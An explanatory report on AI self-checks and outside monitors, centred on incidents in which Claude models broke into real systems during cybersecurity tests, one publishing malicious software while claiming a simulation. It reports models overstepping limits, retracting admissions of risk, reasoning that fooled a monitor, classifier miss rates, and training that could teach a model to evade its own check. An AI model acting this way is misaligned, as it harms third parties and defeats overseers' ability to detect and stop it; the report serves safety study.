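Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the best-documented false belief outside the laboratory. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions gave the models a hacking exercise and said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

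In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic considered the reasoning biased and the behaviour reckless, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude wrote.

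The main evidence of bias comes from comparing Mythos 5 during the run with fresh copies of it. Anthropic showed the copies each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79% of the results as probably real. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and did not address whether the system was real in the other 27%.

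The same weights produced both sets of judgements, so the difference must have come from the context. The model's answers also changed as the context grew. Anthropic stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of about 1,880, that share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the software.

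### What a self-check would have found

All of these tests took place after the incidents, using recordings and replays, but they give a fairly specific estimate of what different self-checks would have found.

Asking the model in the same conversation, just before it published the software, would almost certainly have produced a reassuring answer. Asking earlier might have led it to raise a concern, but it would often have then dismissed the concern. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Pausing the task at the first admission would therefore have worked better than letting the model explain itself.

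A review in a fresh context looks much more promising, given the 79%. But a developer would have had to think of asking whether the system was real, and the 79% does not show how often the copies would have mistaken a simulation for a real system. The advantage was smaller in another incident, in which an internal research model broke into a third party's system. While deliberating about its surroundings, that model treated 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

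Reading the activations might have given a weaker warning. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), an activation verbalizer's explanation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Anthropic treats this as inconclusive because verbalizers invent details.

The wording of a question also made a large difference. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered "yes" 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it had no permission. A self-check that asks who gave permission may therefore find problems that a yes-or-no question misses.

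Recognizing that its target might be real did not reliably stop Mythos 5 from acting outside the test environment. In replays starting just before it committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route.

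The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the limits of its task was the last thing in the context, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a self-check at the start of a task would probably have lost much of its effect long before the harmful action.

An outside monitor made the same mistake. Anthropic uses this monitor, which is based on Claude Opus 4.8, to review transcripts after the actions have taken place. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Having different weights from Mythos 5 did little to prevent the mistake when the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning.

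### How much does a second check add?

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails and on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful cases that the two checks miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. If either check can stop a response, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

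The first term is the probability that both checks would miss the case if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra risk from shared errors. If each check misses 10% of harmful cases, the probability that both miss one is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Harmful responses released per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
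| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check still stops almost half of what the first one misses, but more than five times as much harm gets through as with independent checks. A less accurate second check can therefore be the better addition if its misses are less correlated with the first check's. A second check that independently misses 20% of cases lowers the combined miss rate to 2%, while one that misses only 5% but has a correlation of 0.5 with the first lowers it to about 3.8%.

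Letting either check stop a response increases false alarms. If each wrongly stops 1% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, together they stop almost 2%.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the formula above to test whether choosing a checker from another developer makes errors more independent. They studied 15 open models from five families. They trained probes on each model's activations to judge whether claims were true, then counted how often two models' probes both accepted the same false claim.

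With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some families contained only one model, and these models were less accurate than average, which made pairs across families look worse. With a correction for this, the benefit was still no more than about one percentage point. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a developer would learn more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

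Gorbett and colleagues found that reading models' activations with probes, instead of using the models' answers, reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated with each other as the errors in the models' answers were. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes. The two findings are compatible because Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with other probes.

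They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each judge receives a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. A developer could similarly ask two checks whether a command is safe and, separately, whether it is dangerous. This method can't detect a shared error if both judges consistently choose the wrong side.

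The study may underestimate how correlated errors are in many real checks. Its judges assessed fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing. An attacker who searches for inputs that pass both checks would also find shared errors much more often than they occur by chance.

### Rewarding a model for passing its own check

Suppose developers reward a model during training whenever its responses pass a self-check for harm. The model can earn that reward if it stops producing harmful responses, but also if it produces harmful responses that the check doesn't recognise.

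Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drafts are harmful, that the check flags 80 of them, and that training penalises the model for those 80. The model might learn to replace 40 of them with harmless drafts and the other 40 with harmful drafts of the kind the check misses. The check would then flag none of the harmful drafts, so the problem would seem to be gone, but 60 of every 1,000 drafts would still be harmful, including the 20 that the check missed from the start.

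This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Training strengthens whatever leads to a high reward, and changing a reply's wording may be easier than changing its advice. A self-check adds another way to raise the reward. The same weights produce the response and the verdict, so training could lead the model to judge its own responses more leniently.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports as a training signal for the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Training the observer changed the assistant, and according to the paper, training the assistant could plausibly affect the observer too.

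Using a check to block responses does not change the model's weights, so it does not create this pressure directly. But developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a check create a weaker form of it. They can reduce the risk by using the check to find the cause of a problem, fixing that cause, and measuring the result with a different test.

For example, Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible. In a separate evaluation of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, this version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because of concerns that they made the model lazy, and now says that leaving them out was a mistake.

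### Auto mode, an outside check in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. It checks proposed actions before they take effect, but low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without this check.

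The classifier is a separate Claude model, Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's design. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything the agent has written to explain itself, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it. It also removes the results of tool calls, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A probe scans those results separately and warns the agent if they look suspicious. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

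The design separates the classifier from the agent much more in context than in weights. The same company trained both, and if the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6, their weights are identical.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

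| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Attempts to send out data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% corresponds to about nine actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

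The database case could fail in this way. The classifier might recognise that deleting 200 accounts is irreversible but allow it because the user asked for it. It would not see the rule that deletes the invoices, even if the agent had read the configuration, because the software removes tool results from the classifier's input. The remedy is to give the classifier trusted facts that do not pass through the agent. Anthropic now does this for some commands. For example, the classifier receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

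Giving a monitor more context seems to help it catch attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its environment, and the miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples it had studied.

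### Auto mode compared with human approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. It supported the first decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

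The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual, since none of their own work was at risk. But Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of permission requests, so the study probably reflects a real problem. A person has different weaknesses from a model, but this adds little protection if the person has stopped reading the requests.

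Another test in the same announcement is less informative about auto mode, because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. The testers hid instructions in material that the agents would read. These attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, and never against three Claude models with it on.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode also brings in the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

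### Would outside monitors have caught the incidents?

Auto mode was not running during the cybersecurity incidents, but Anthropic later applied auto mode's classifier to the recorded actions. The table compares the results with those of the offline monitor, which normally reads the agent's reasoning.

| Incident | Offline monitor | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the reasoning removed | Blocked 66% of actions |
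| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Blocked 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm | Blocked 7% of actions |

Withholding the reasoning from the monitor would have helped greatly in the first incident and done serious harm in the third. In the third, the research model's actions looked much like a normal exercise, and auto mode's classifier has instructions not to block intended exercise activity. Little in the actions showed that they were harming anyone. A developer who can run both kinds of monitor has good reason to do so, since a monitor that doesn't see the reasoning can catch harmful actions despite a convincing explanation, and one that does can catch harmful reasoning behind ordinary-looking actions.

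The block rates do not directly measure how much harm auto mode would have prevented. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action, which the classifier also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target.

Monitors can also compare many runs, which a check inside one run cannot do. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs that all attacked the same real company. Each run began from its own mistaken assumption, but a monitor with access to all four could have noticed that the same outside company kept appearing. Anthropic's first search of its records covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A later search began with about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Such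 searches come too late to prevent the first case, but they can reveal a pattern before it continues.

Harm can also go unnoticed when one agent passes work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so even an unauthorised task looks legitimate. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and examines everything the second agent did before its results are returned.

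### What a self-check still contributes

An outside monitor usually has to wait for something to examine. Auto mode's classifier needs a proposed command, and the offline monitor needs actions that have already taken place. A probe can raise an alarm while the model is still reading the prompt or reasoning, and it needs very little computation. It can also use information that never appears in the text. The trained observer had its largest advantage over other methods in detecting influences that a transcript may not show, such as whether an irrelevant note had shifted an estimate.

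*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) tested two simple self-check prompts on models that faced conflicting instructions of different priority. One checked the input for conflicts, and the other checked the answer for violations. Neither required training, and they substantially improved on the models' usual behaviour in several settings. But the input check could miss failures that appeared only in the final response, and the output check added delay and still accepted some faulty answers.

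An outside program that tracks simple behaviour can be more reliable than asking an agent how it is doing. *CURA* (2026) studied agents that operate computers and found that simple behavioural signals predicted failure better than the agents' own reports. One agent tended to fail by getting stuck in loops, so repeated actions were a warning sign. Another produced clean-looking records but wrote unusually many tokens on tasks whose results it then misreported. The best signals differed between the two, so a developer would have to choose and calibrate them for each agent.

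These differences favour using a self-check to add caution, but never to override an outside monitor's objection. In the Mythos 5 incident, the same fault produced both the model's actions and its confidence. AI control researchers design protocols meant to work even if the model is untrustworthy, so these protocols cannot rely on the model's self-report.

A model also needs a way to act on what its self-check finds. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that it could not complete the task. It tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into somebody else's system. The internal research model had also lost its target before it began attacking other systems. When Anthropic replayed its run with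 a working command for ending an impossible task, the model used it within four turns every time.
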